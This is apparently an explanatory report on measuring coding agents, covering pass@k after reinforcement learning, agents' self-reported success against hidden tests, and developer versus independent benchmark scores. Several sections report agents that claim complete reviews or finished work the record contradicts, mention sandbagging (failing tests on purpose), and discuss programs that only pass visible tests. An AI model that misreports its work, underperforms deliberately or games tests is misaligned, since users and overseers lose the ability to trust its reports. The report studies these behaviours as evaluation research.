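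Some later work supports this view. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 school arithmetic problems wrong when it always chose its most likely next word, and got them right after training. The original model could solve all 29 when it was given 64 sampled attempts at each. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: without exploration from outside, the training mostly changes how often a model produces answers it could already produce.

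In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k credits right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and that more attempts give a model more chances to guess one. They counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that count, the trained model beat the base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, but showed no gain on Minerva. A small language model judged the reasoning, with manual checks on some difficult cases, so the result depends partly on how well that model spots flawed reasoning.

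Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and manually checked the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. Of 25 arithmetic problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. The researchers also argue that the objection is weaker for code, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by guesswork. That depends on how thorough the tests are, since each extra attempt is another chance for an incorrect program to pass.

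Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a different reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@k falls but deny that the model has learned nothing new. Training typically makes eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so cause it to fail on other problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

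They also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in the eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that hard problems do the most to widen what a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that small amounts of guidance from a teacher model can make some otherwise unsolved problems solvable. These results fit well with the claim that standard training often loses more than it gains at large k, but they make it hard to maintain the broader claim that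 reinforcement learning can never add anything.

Most of this evidence comes from models that write one answer without using tools. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might change the result, and the first studies of agents suggest that it does. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, compared with 77 before training, gaining five and losing one. They call this a genuine expansion, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On 100 mathematics problems without the tool, the agent gained three and lost three, which suggests how much such counts can change without any improvement.

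*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from four kinds of task, including multi-turn coding. The trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as k increased. But when T, the number of turns allowed, was small, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better.

The likely reason is that training mainly taught the agents to recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues put a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in identical situations partway through coding tasks. The trained version chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. Just after an inserted error, it did so 67.3% of the time, and it finished 38.5% of those tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. Recovering from an error takes extra turns, so an evaluator who sets a tight turn limit could miss a benefit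 of training that would appear under a looser one.

A higher pass@1 is a real gain for the user who delegates a task once, whichever side is right, but it is weak evidence that the model can now do something that was out of reach before. Whether a task is out of reach depends on the number of attempts, k, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct program if k were astronomically large, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who wants to know whether training has added a dangerous ability should compare both models at a k that an attacker could realistically use, with enough turns to finish. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

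### If the model is not trying

All these measures reflect an agent's ability only if it is trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would get a low pass@1 regardless of its ability. If it held back on only some runs, pass@k would probably still show that it could do the task, but if it failed every time, both scores would be zero.

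A high score on a dangerous task is strong evidence that the model can do it, because sound hidden tests are hard to pass without the necessary ability. Failing on purpose is easy, so a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators have good reason to think that the model was trying. They also need good reason to think that a better harness, more turns or more attempts would not have changed the result.

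## How well do agents' own reports of success match the hidden results?

Coding agents usually end a task with a message that describes what they did and whether it worked. Counting these messages costs nothing and requires no hidden tests, so it is a tempting way to measure success. Agent-reported success, or the claimed rate, depends on the held-out score as follows:

claimed rate = h × P(claim | success) + (1 − h) × P(claim | failure)

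where h is held-out pass@1. P(claim | success) is the share of accepted attempts that the agent declares complete, and P(claim | failure) is the share of rejected attempts that it declares complete. The identity always holds, because every claim comes from an attempt that the hidden verifier either accepted or rejected.

An agent's claimed success rate can be nearly right on easy tasks and far too high on hard ones, even if it claims success on the same share of its failures in both cases. Suppose an agent reports success on every task it solves and on a third of those it fails. If its held-out pass@1 is 90%, it claims success on 93% of tasks, and 96% of those claims are true. If its held-out pass@1 is 10%, it claims success on 40% of tasks, and 25% of those claims are true.

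The claimed rate can also match h by accident. False claims of success raise it and successes the agent fails to claim lower it, so the two errors cancel out when they are equally common.

### Claims and verdicts in a robot simulator

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded both agents' claims of success and the hidden verdicts in *CodeActionBench*. The agents write programs that control a simulated two-armed robot, using only camera images and feedback from the robot. The 25 tasks include stacking blocks, opening a microwave and hanging a mug on a rack. An agent ends its attempt by calling `done` with a written report and a true-or-false claim of success. A hidden verifier, whose verdict the agent never learns, then checks where the objects ended up or, for four tasks, whether a required event took place.

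The researchers tested nine combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task, or 75 attempts per combination. They published full counts of claims for three combinations. Two used harnesses from the models' makers, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the third used a reference harness that the researchers wrote. The claimed rates in the table are calculated from these counts.

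| Configuration | Successes claimed | Failures claimed as successes | Claimed rate | Held-out pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 54 of 55 | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 36 of 37 | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 65.3% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 54.7% | 45.3% |

For Opus 5 in the reference harness, the identity gives a claimed success rate of 0.493 × 0.973 + 0.507 × 0.342 = 0.653. All three claimed rates are higher than the hidden pass rates, but by different amounts, which distorts the comparison between agents. Astra leads Opus 5 in the reference harness by 24 points on hidden results, but by less than 11 points on claimed success.

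The gap between Opus 5's reported success and its hidden results is 9 points in Claude Code and 16 in the reference harness. It made nearly as many false claims in Claude Code, but it also left four successes unclaimed there, which partly offset them. In three of those four attempts, it reached a time or tool limit before it could report anything.

The table counts attempts that end without a claim as unclaimed. Dropping them would give Opus 5 in Claude Code a claimed rate of 41 out of 54, or 76%, about 31 points above its held-out pass@1.

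Across all nine configurations, the agents claimed success in 247 of 675 attempts, and the verifier accepted 184 of the 675. The agents made false claims in only 15% of their failures, partly because 345 of the 491 failures ended without any claim, almost always at a limit. In the 146 failures where the agent gave a verdict, it claimed success in 74, about half. A low rate of false claims can therefore simply mean that agents often reached a limit before giving a verdict.

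These samples are small. Astra's 15% is based on 20 failures and has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 36%, so the evidence that it makes fewer false claims than Opus 5 is weak. There is much stronger evidence that Opus 5 claims more successes than it achieves.

### The agent's own tests

A coding agent seems to have a better basis for its claims than a robot relying on its camera, because it can write and run tests. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well those tests predict the hidden result. The researchers, most of them at the technology company Tencent, took 73 tasks from the histories of open-source projects. In each task, the agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a job, the second adds a function that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third lets jobs accept files.

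The agent receives the specification for one stage at a time and builds on its own earlier code. After each stage, hidden tests check both the new and the existing behaviour. The agent doesn't see the results, and nobody repairs a failed stage before the next one begins. The tasks contain 263 stages, so the ten agents in the study produced 2,630 stage results.

The last test the agent ran passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages where the agent's last test had failed.

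If a passing self-test counts as a claim of success, these figures fit the identity above. The agents' tests passed in about 77% of the stages that succeeded and 70% of the stages that failed:

0.504 × 0.772 + 0.496 × 0.704 = 0.738

Self-tests provide little information when they pass almost as often on bad work as on good work. The weak relationship between self-tests and hidden tests doesn't seem to be due to differences in difficulty. When Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of stages passed the hidden tests after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the agent with the best hidden results, the overall figures were 68.6% and 68.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished 97.3% of its stages with a passing self-test, and about half of those passed the hidden tests.

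The result of the previous stage was a much better predictor. The next stage passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that failed. When the agent's self-test passed, these figures were only slightly higher, at 71.3% and 24.5%. An agent that builds on broken code therefore still tends to pass its own tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, agents never noticed the earlier error, according to labels assigned by a majority vote of three language models. One of the three, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the ten agents tested, but a human reviewer who had not seen the labels reached the same judgement in 56 of the 60 cases checked.

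Agents usually dismissed the failures that their own tests found. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. The obvious way to find out is to run the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but the agent had done this in only 23 of the 321, so it seldom had the evidence to know. Some of the explanations were probably correct even so, since nearly half of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests for new behaviour.

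### Why self-written tests repeat the author's mistake

When an agent writes both a program and its test, one misreading of the specification can affect both. Suppose the specification says that orders over $50 ship free, and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly $50. It writes the program that way, then writes a test to check that a $50 order ships free. The test passes. It would have caught a typing error, but it can't catch the misreading. A hidden test based on the specification would check that a $50 order is charged for shipping, and the program would fail.

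The failures in *FEATUREARC* fit this explanation. Wang, Wu and colleagues looked at stages in which the agent started from sound code, tested every requirement in the specification and finished with a passing test. In 239 of these stages, the hidden tests for new behaviour still failed. Of these failures, 54.4% were labelled as wrong logic or a misread specification, and 24.3% as a missed case or an incomplete implementation.

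The hidden tests might instead have required something the agent could not have known. To check this, the first author examined 60 of these stages and identified where the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet came from. The specifications stated it outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and in the other 14 it followed from the code the agent had been given. Unfair tests are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, though this conclusion rests on the judgment of one person who had helped build the benchmark.

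Wrong names cause a simpler version of the same problem. In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests for new behaviour, the tests did not compile with the agent's code, often because a function was missing or had the wrong type of input. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one. An agent's own test can't reveal a wrong name because it calls the function by the name the agent chose.

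Writing tests still seems to be worthwhile. Agents passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of the stages where they tested every requirement, compared with 42.1% of the stages where they tested only some requirements. The gap was about as large among agents working on the same stage. Careful testing may have caused the difference, or agents that test carefully may also write better code.

### Claims about work that never happened

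An agent that wrongly claims success may have misjudged its result, but it has a record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review every file in a collection and report how they had scoped the review, then checked which files the agents had opened.

The five collections included a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs and the code of a billing service. Each fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so finishing the review was possible. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

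A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of any tool used by the agent or by a subagent, a helper to which the agent had passed part of the work. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model then compared each final report with the list of unread files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 213 it didn't mention the unread files, and in 152 it admitted leaving files unread.

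Grok-4.6's reports look better than Claude Opus 5's if only explicit false claims count, but Opus 5 told its user about incomplete reviews more often. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, and did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. Opus 5 made explicit false claims in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest.

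Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. But a user who knows that a review is incomplete can ask for another.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agents to use subagents made them open every file more often but did little to improve their reports. In 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agent did not disclose that the review was incomplete.

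These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers chose large collections with nested folders because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The study shows that agents make such claims without pressure or instruction to mislead, but five collections are too few to estimate how often they do so elsewhere.

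### Reports from real programming sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between programmers and agents in public software projects in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled one work report per session and compared its claims with the agent's earlier actions and their results. They called a claim "unfaithful" if the record contradicted it or if it clearly asserted more than the record established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

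A report can make many claims and get a minor one wrong, so this figure is not a rate of false success. One agent correctly added four entries to a project's list of pending jobs, which brought the total from 6 to 10, but reported that it had grown to 14.

In a second collection, the researchers analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real progress. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request had not changed. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. The percentage covers only problems that users noticed, which may differ from the ones they missed.

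Users sent a median of three further messages to deal with a disputed claim, and nine or more in about a tenth of cases. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When given a one-sentence request instead, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The detector needs no hidden tests, but it can find only conflicts between the report and the record. If the agent misread the task and tested its misreading, the record may contain nothing that contradicts the claim.

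### An error is not always a false statement

A claim of success that the hidden tests contradict can have three different causes.

The agent may have made an honest mistake. It did the work it described and its tests passed, but it had misunderstood the specification, as in the shipping example. Its report is correct that the tests passed but wrong that the feature works, and nothing the agent had seen would have revealed the error.

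An agent may claim more than it has checked. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested whether a plugin would start by connecting it to a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. The agent had run the test it reported, but passing with a stand-in didn't show that the plugin would start with the real program.

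The record of what an agent did may contradict its claim of success. An agent that reports a complete review after opening half of the files has made a false statement whether or not it missed a defect, so the hidden result is irrelevant here. The hidden result also can't distinguish among the three causes, so someone has to read the record to tell them apart.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agent could try what it built on two example cases, and the researchers then tested the finished version on six hidden ones. The 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 of them scored zero.

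Nearly all of these builders got poor results, but the researchers found claims of completion that the builders' own records contradicted in only 6 of the 42 final reports they checked. In a separate set of tasks, where the builder had to improve an existing agent, they found such claims in 3 of 19 reports. A builder may truthfully report that its product passed both example cases even if the product fails on everything else.

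The rate of 6 in 42 (14%) in *AgentSWE* is lower than the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but the studies counted different things. *AgentSWE* counted only claims of completion that the builder's records contradicted, while Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, including those that merely went beyond the evidence. Both sets of labels also depend on judgment. In *AgentSWE*, AI agents drafted the labels and its authors reviewed them.

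None of these studies shows that an agent intended to deceive, and Smyth and colleagues say their definition requires no inference about intent. They suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. If grading during training relies mainly on an agent's final message, a confident report of unfinished work could score higher than an honest one. They didn't test this explanation, but they cite some support for it. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, though the rate might have been higher without the new training.

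### When self-reports are informative

How much a claim reveals depends on how much more often the agent makes it after a success than after a failure:

odds of success given a claim = h/(1 − h) × P(claim | success)/P(claim | failure)

If the last ratio is 1, an agent's claim of success is no evidence that it succeeded. In *CodeActionBench*, the ratio was about 6.5 for GPT-6 Astra and about 3 for Claude Opus 5 in either harness. For passing self-tests in *FEATUREARC*, it was about 1.1. The comparison is loose because a passing test is not the same as a final judgment that the work is complete. Success may also have been easier for the robot agents to judge. A camera image can show whether one block is on top of another, but checking a program's output requires knowing what the output should be.

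Admissions of failure are much more reliable than claims of success. The robot agents admitted failure 74 times, and 72 of those admissions matched the hidden verifier's result. In *AgentSWE*, the builder's records didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure. A user can therefore usually act on an admission without checking it, by running the agent again or giving the task to a person. But agents admitted only a minority of their failures. The robot agents admitted 72 of 491, and the file reviewers disclosed 152 of 774 incomplete reviews.

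An evaluator with hidden results for some tasks can also use claims to estimate h for others. Rearranging the first identity gives

h = (claimed rate − P(claim | failure)) / (P(claim | success) − P(claim | failure))

Estimating h from the claimed rate works only if the agent is as likely to claim success on the new tasks as on the old ones, both when it succeeds and when it fails. This is doubtful when the new tasks are harder or longer. The probabilities of claiming success in these two cases must also be far apart. They differ by 63 points for Opus 5 in the reference harness, so a 1-point error in the claimed rate changes the estimate of h by 1.6 points. They differ by only 7 points for the self-tests in *FEATUREARC*, so the same error changes the estimate by about 15 points.

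## How do developers' published scores compare with independent measurements?

A developer's benchmark score usually comes from hidden tests, so it is much better evidence than an agent's own claim of success. But the developer also chooses the harness, the settings and which result to publish, so even accurate scores can be impossible to compare. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI listed its GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 84.3%. Anthropic listed Mythos 5 at 88.0%, using a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) shows both figures. Sol leads by 4.5 points using OpenAI's figure for Mythos 5 and by 0.8 points using Anthropic's, and both figures could be correct.

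### Choices that raise or lower a score

Developers usually get higher scores from a harness that suits their model. Brand and Denain report that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on the same benchmark changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the openly available Kimi K2 Thinking.

More thinking time usually raises the score too. Recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports "the maximum at any effort" for each benchmark. This shows the model at its best, but choosing the highest score also favors lucky runs. If six settings are equally good and each gets one run, the highest score will on average be 1.27 standard deviations too high. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points that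 Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, the excess would be 1.9 points. Publishing the best of five identical runs would add 1.7 points.

Looser limits on time or turns also raise scores. OpenAI tested whether its models could turn recent flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI put the 5.5% in its table and the 11.5% in a footnote. The newer Astra scored 39.0%, which is seven times the score in the table but about three times the one in the footnote. A tight limit on an older model can therefore exaggerate a newer model's progress.

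Scores also rise when a good selector picks which of several attempts to submit. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1) and 99.2% within four. OpenAI labels both figures and puts the pass@1 score in its main table. GPT-5.6 Sol's "Ultra" mode, which divides the work among several agents, scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the ordinary version scored 88.8%.

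Omitting tasks that won't run, as OpenAI did for o3 and o4-mini, raises the score if the agent would have failed them, but the effect is probably small. According to Epoch AI's SWE-bench page, leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's public leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

A score can rise or fall when the benchmark's version changes. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated verifiers, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. Changing the scoring rule can matter even more. Artificial Analysis ran Astra on 657 private AutomationBench tasks, in which agents carry out business workflows. Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit, but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule. OpenAI's figure for the same benchmark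 is 41.4%, which nearly matches the share of completed workflows but would look 27 points too low if compared with the partial-credit score.

Safeguards can lower a model's score. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but when its safety classifier detects a problem, the older Opus 4.8 takes over mid-task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, a difference that R&D World (2026) attributes to these interruptions.

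Developers also choose which benchmarks to publish. Baack (2026) argues that they feature only some of the benchmarks they run, chosen to highlight a model's strengths. This doesn't change any single score, but it can make the model look better overall. OpenAI's table for Astra does include some benchmarks where another model scored higher. For example, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

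### The same model scored twice

The table compares developers' scores with outside measurements of the same model. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in mini-SWE-agent, according to a copy of its announcement in the newsletter The Code. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gives results for OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tested models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's standard harness in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* is Terminus-2, which offers only a command line.

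Some of the figures come from secondary sources. Morph and Wombatech relay the results of Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro. For SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark team's runs come from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), the Epoch AI pair from gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and the other developers' scores from R&D World.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Outside minus developer |
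|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% (harness not stated, best effort) | 59.1% (Artificial Analysis, mini-SWE-agent, max) | +1.2 |
| Same | Same | 56% (Artificial Analysis, Codex, max) | −2 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Pro | 57.7% (harness not stated, xhigh) | 50.5% (CAIS, Terminus-2, xhigh) | −7.2 |
| Same | Same | 54.7% (CAIS, Codex, xhigh) | −3.0 |
| Same | Same | 59.1% (Scale, mini-SWE-agent, xhigh) | +1.4 |
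| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% (harness and effort not stated) | 56.7% (CAIS, Terminus-2, effort not stated) | +3.3 |
| Same | Same | 51.9% (Scale, harness not stated, thinking on) | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 51.6% (harness and effort not stated) | 51.4% (CAIS, Terminus-2, effort not stated) | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% (harness and effort not stated) | 68% (Epoch AI, own harness, effort not stated) | −8 |
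| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% (harness and effort not stated) | 72.8% (SWE-bench team, mini-SWE-agent, high) | −7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (harness and effort not stated) | 76.8% (SWE-bench team, mini-SWE-agent, high) | −4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% (harness and effort not stated) | 74.2% (SWE-bench team, mini-SWE-agent, effort not stated) | −2.0 |

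The number of runs is known only for Artificial Analysis's 59.1%, which is an average over three runs. The variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured could explain most of the smaller gaps, but not the gaps of 7 and 8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the outside scores are lower than the developers', but these pairs are not a random sample, so the average difference would mean little. Outside scores for the same model also vary. GPT-5.4's range from 50.5% to 59.1%, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI published. Outside scores still depend on the evaluator's choices.

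Those choices can reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 scores 4.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in the developers' figures, but 6.2 points lower when CAIS runs both in a common harness. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro in the developers' figures but lower in the SWE-bench team's runs.

Astra's two scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.9% and 59.1%, differ by less than one task out of 66. OpenAI's figure may not be a separate measurement. Its table lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.1%, the same as the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page, so OpenAI may have taken some of its numbers from there. Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is smaller in OpenAI's table (2.1 points) than in Artificial Analysis's results (7.1 points).

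Astra's results on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, agree less well. OpenAI reports 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis ran both in Codex and got 68% and 72%, so Astra, the newer model, scored lower. Artificial Analysis doesn't say which version of DeepSWE it used, so its scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

Published and independent scores agree more closely on benchmarks that need little harness. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could have missed a small bias, but for most of these models it rules out gaps as large as the largest in the table. Agentic scores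 sometimes agree too. For GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI reported 64.0% with the Codex harness and Anthropic reported 64.7% with Terminus-2, according to *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*.

Comparing a developer's score for one model with an independent score for another can make the developer look less reliable than it is. Anthropic's own score for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro is 1.5 points above Scale's 51.9%. Wombatech instead compares Scale's score with Anthropic's 69.2% for Opus 4.8, a newer model, and attributes the difference to Anthropic's harness.

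### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of actions the agent uses with the number people need. This is not a pass@1 score, but it gives an unusually clear example of how the harness can affect a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

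The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its model. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long, which is called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six effort settings. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

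ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. For that comparison, the relevant Astra score is 62.7%, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 99.9% measures how well it plays with the memory features that its developer provides, so that score would be more useful to a customer who uses those features.

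Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% and 30.2% from the Standard harness, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without explaining the difference. Other models might also gain from a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes an agent harness, claims to have reached 99.95% with Opus 5. ARC Prize has not verified that result, but if it is correct, Astra's 99.9% is little evidence of whether Astra is the better model.

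### When outside tests underestimate a model

Developers argue that they know how to get the best from their models and that outsiders often don't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this case for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff examined the model's failed games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model had to work out the game again at each move, with an incomplete record of what it had already tried. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

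This is a strong argument, because OpenAI already used both settings in its products and had trained its models to work that way. A common harness is less fair to models trained to rely on features it lacks. But OpenAI looked for a problem because the score was disappointing. A developer that investigates only its low scores will raise its results on average, even if each correction is legitimate.

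Outside evaluators have also found faults in their own setups. Brand and Denain measured DeepSeek R1-0528 at 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. They found that in their own harness, some models often failed because they couldn't call the tools. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly after its February 2026 upgrade. Scores also depend on how the evaluator connects to the model. Epoch AI cites a claim by MiniMax, a developer, that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through its own interface than through a standard one.

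Strong models can score very well on some benchmarks with a simple harness. On Vals AI's archived SWE-bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on the Verified tasks with mini-SWE-agent, and two other models scored above 96%, so a tailored harness could add little. The harness matters more on ARC-AGI-3, probably because the games last long enough for an agent to lose track of what it has learned.

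Outsiders can better separate the effect of the harness from other differences by running the developer's own harness. CAIS tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, after blocking access to GitHub and to old code changes that could reveal the answers. With the Terminus-2 harness, the three models scored 7.2, 16.1 and 15.0 points below OpenAI's figures. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex, they scored 3.0, 3.7 and 0.3 points below. The harness therefore accounts for most of the gap for all three. The rest could come from chance, different computers or the blocked shortcuts, but CAIS doesn't report enough runs to tell.

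## What happens when an agent works or trains against tests it can see?

Coding agents often have a test suite, which they run between edits until their program passes. But many programs can pass any finite suite, and only some of them do what the task asked. A function meant to sort any list could pass five tests because it sorts correctly, because it handles lists of up to ten items, or because it stores the five expected answers.

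Searching for a program that passes makes the visible score less informative. Suppose each draft an agent writes has probability g of being correct and probability w of being wrong but passing the visible tests anyway. If the agent keeps writing independent drafts until one passes, its final program is correct with probability

g / (g + w)

With w = 3%, the final program after the search is correct 91% of the time on an easy task (g = 30%) and 25% of the time on a hard one (g = 1%). The visible score is 100% in both cases, so it exceeds the true success rate by 9 points on the easy task and 75 points on the hard one. With only one draft per task, the gap would have been 3 points on either task.

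Real agents revise their drafts instead of starting over, so the formula is only a rough guide. The formula illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

### The gap between visible and hidden scores

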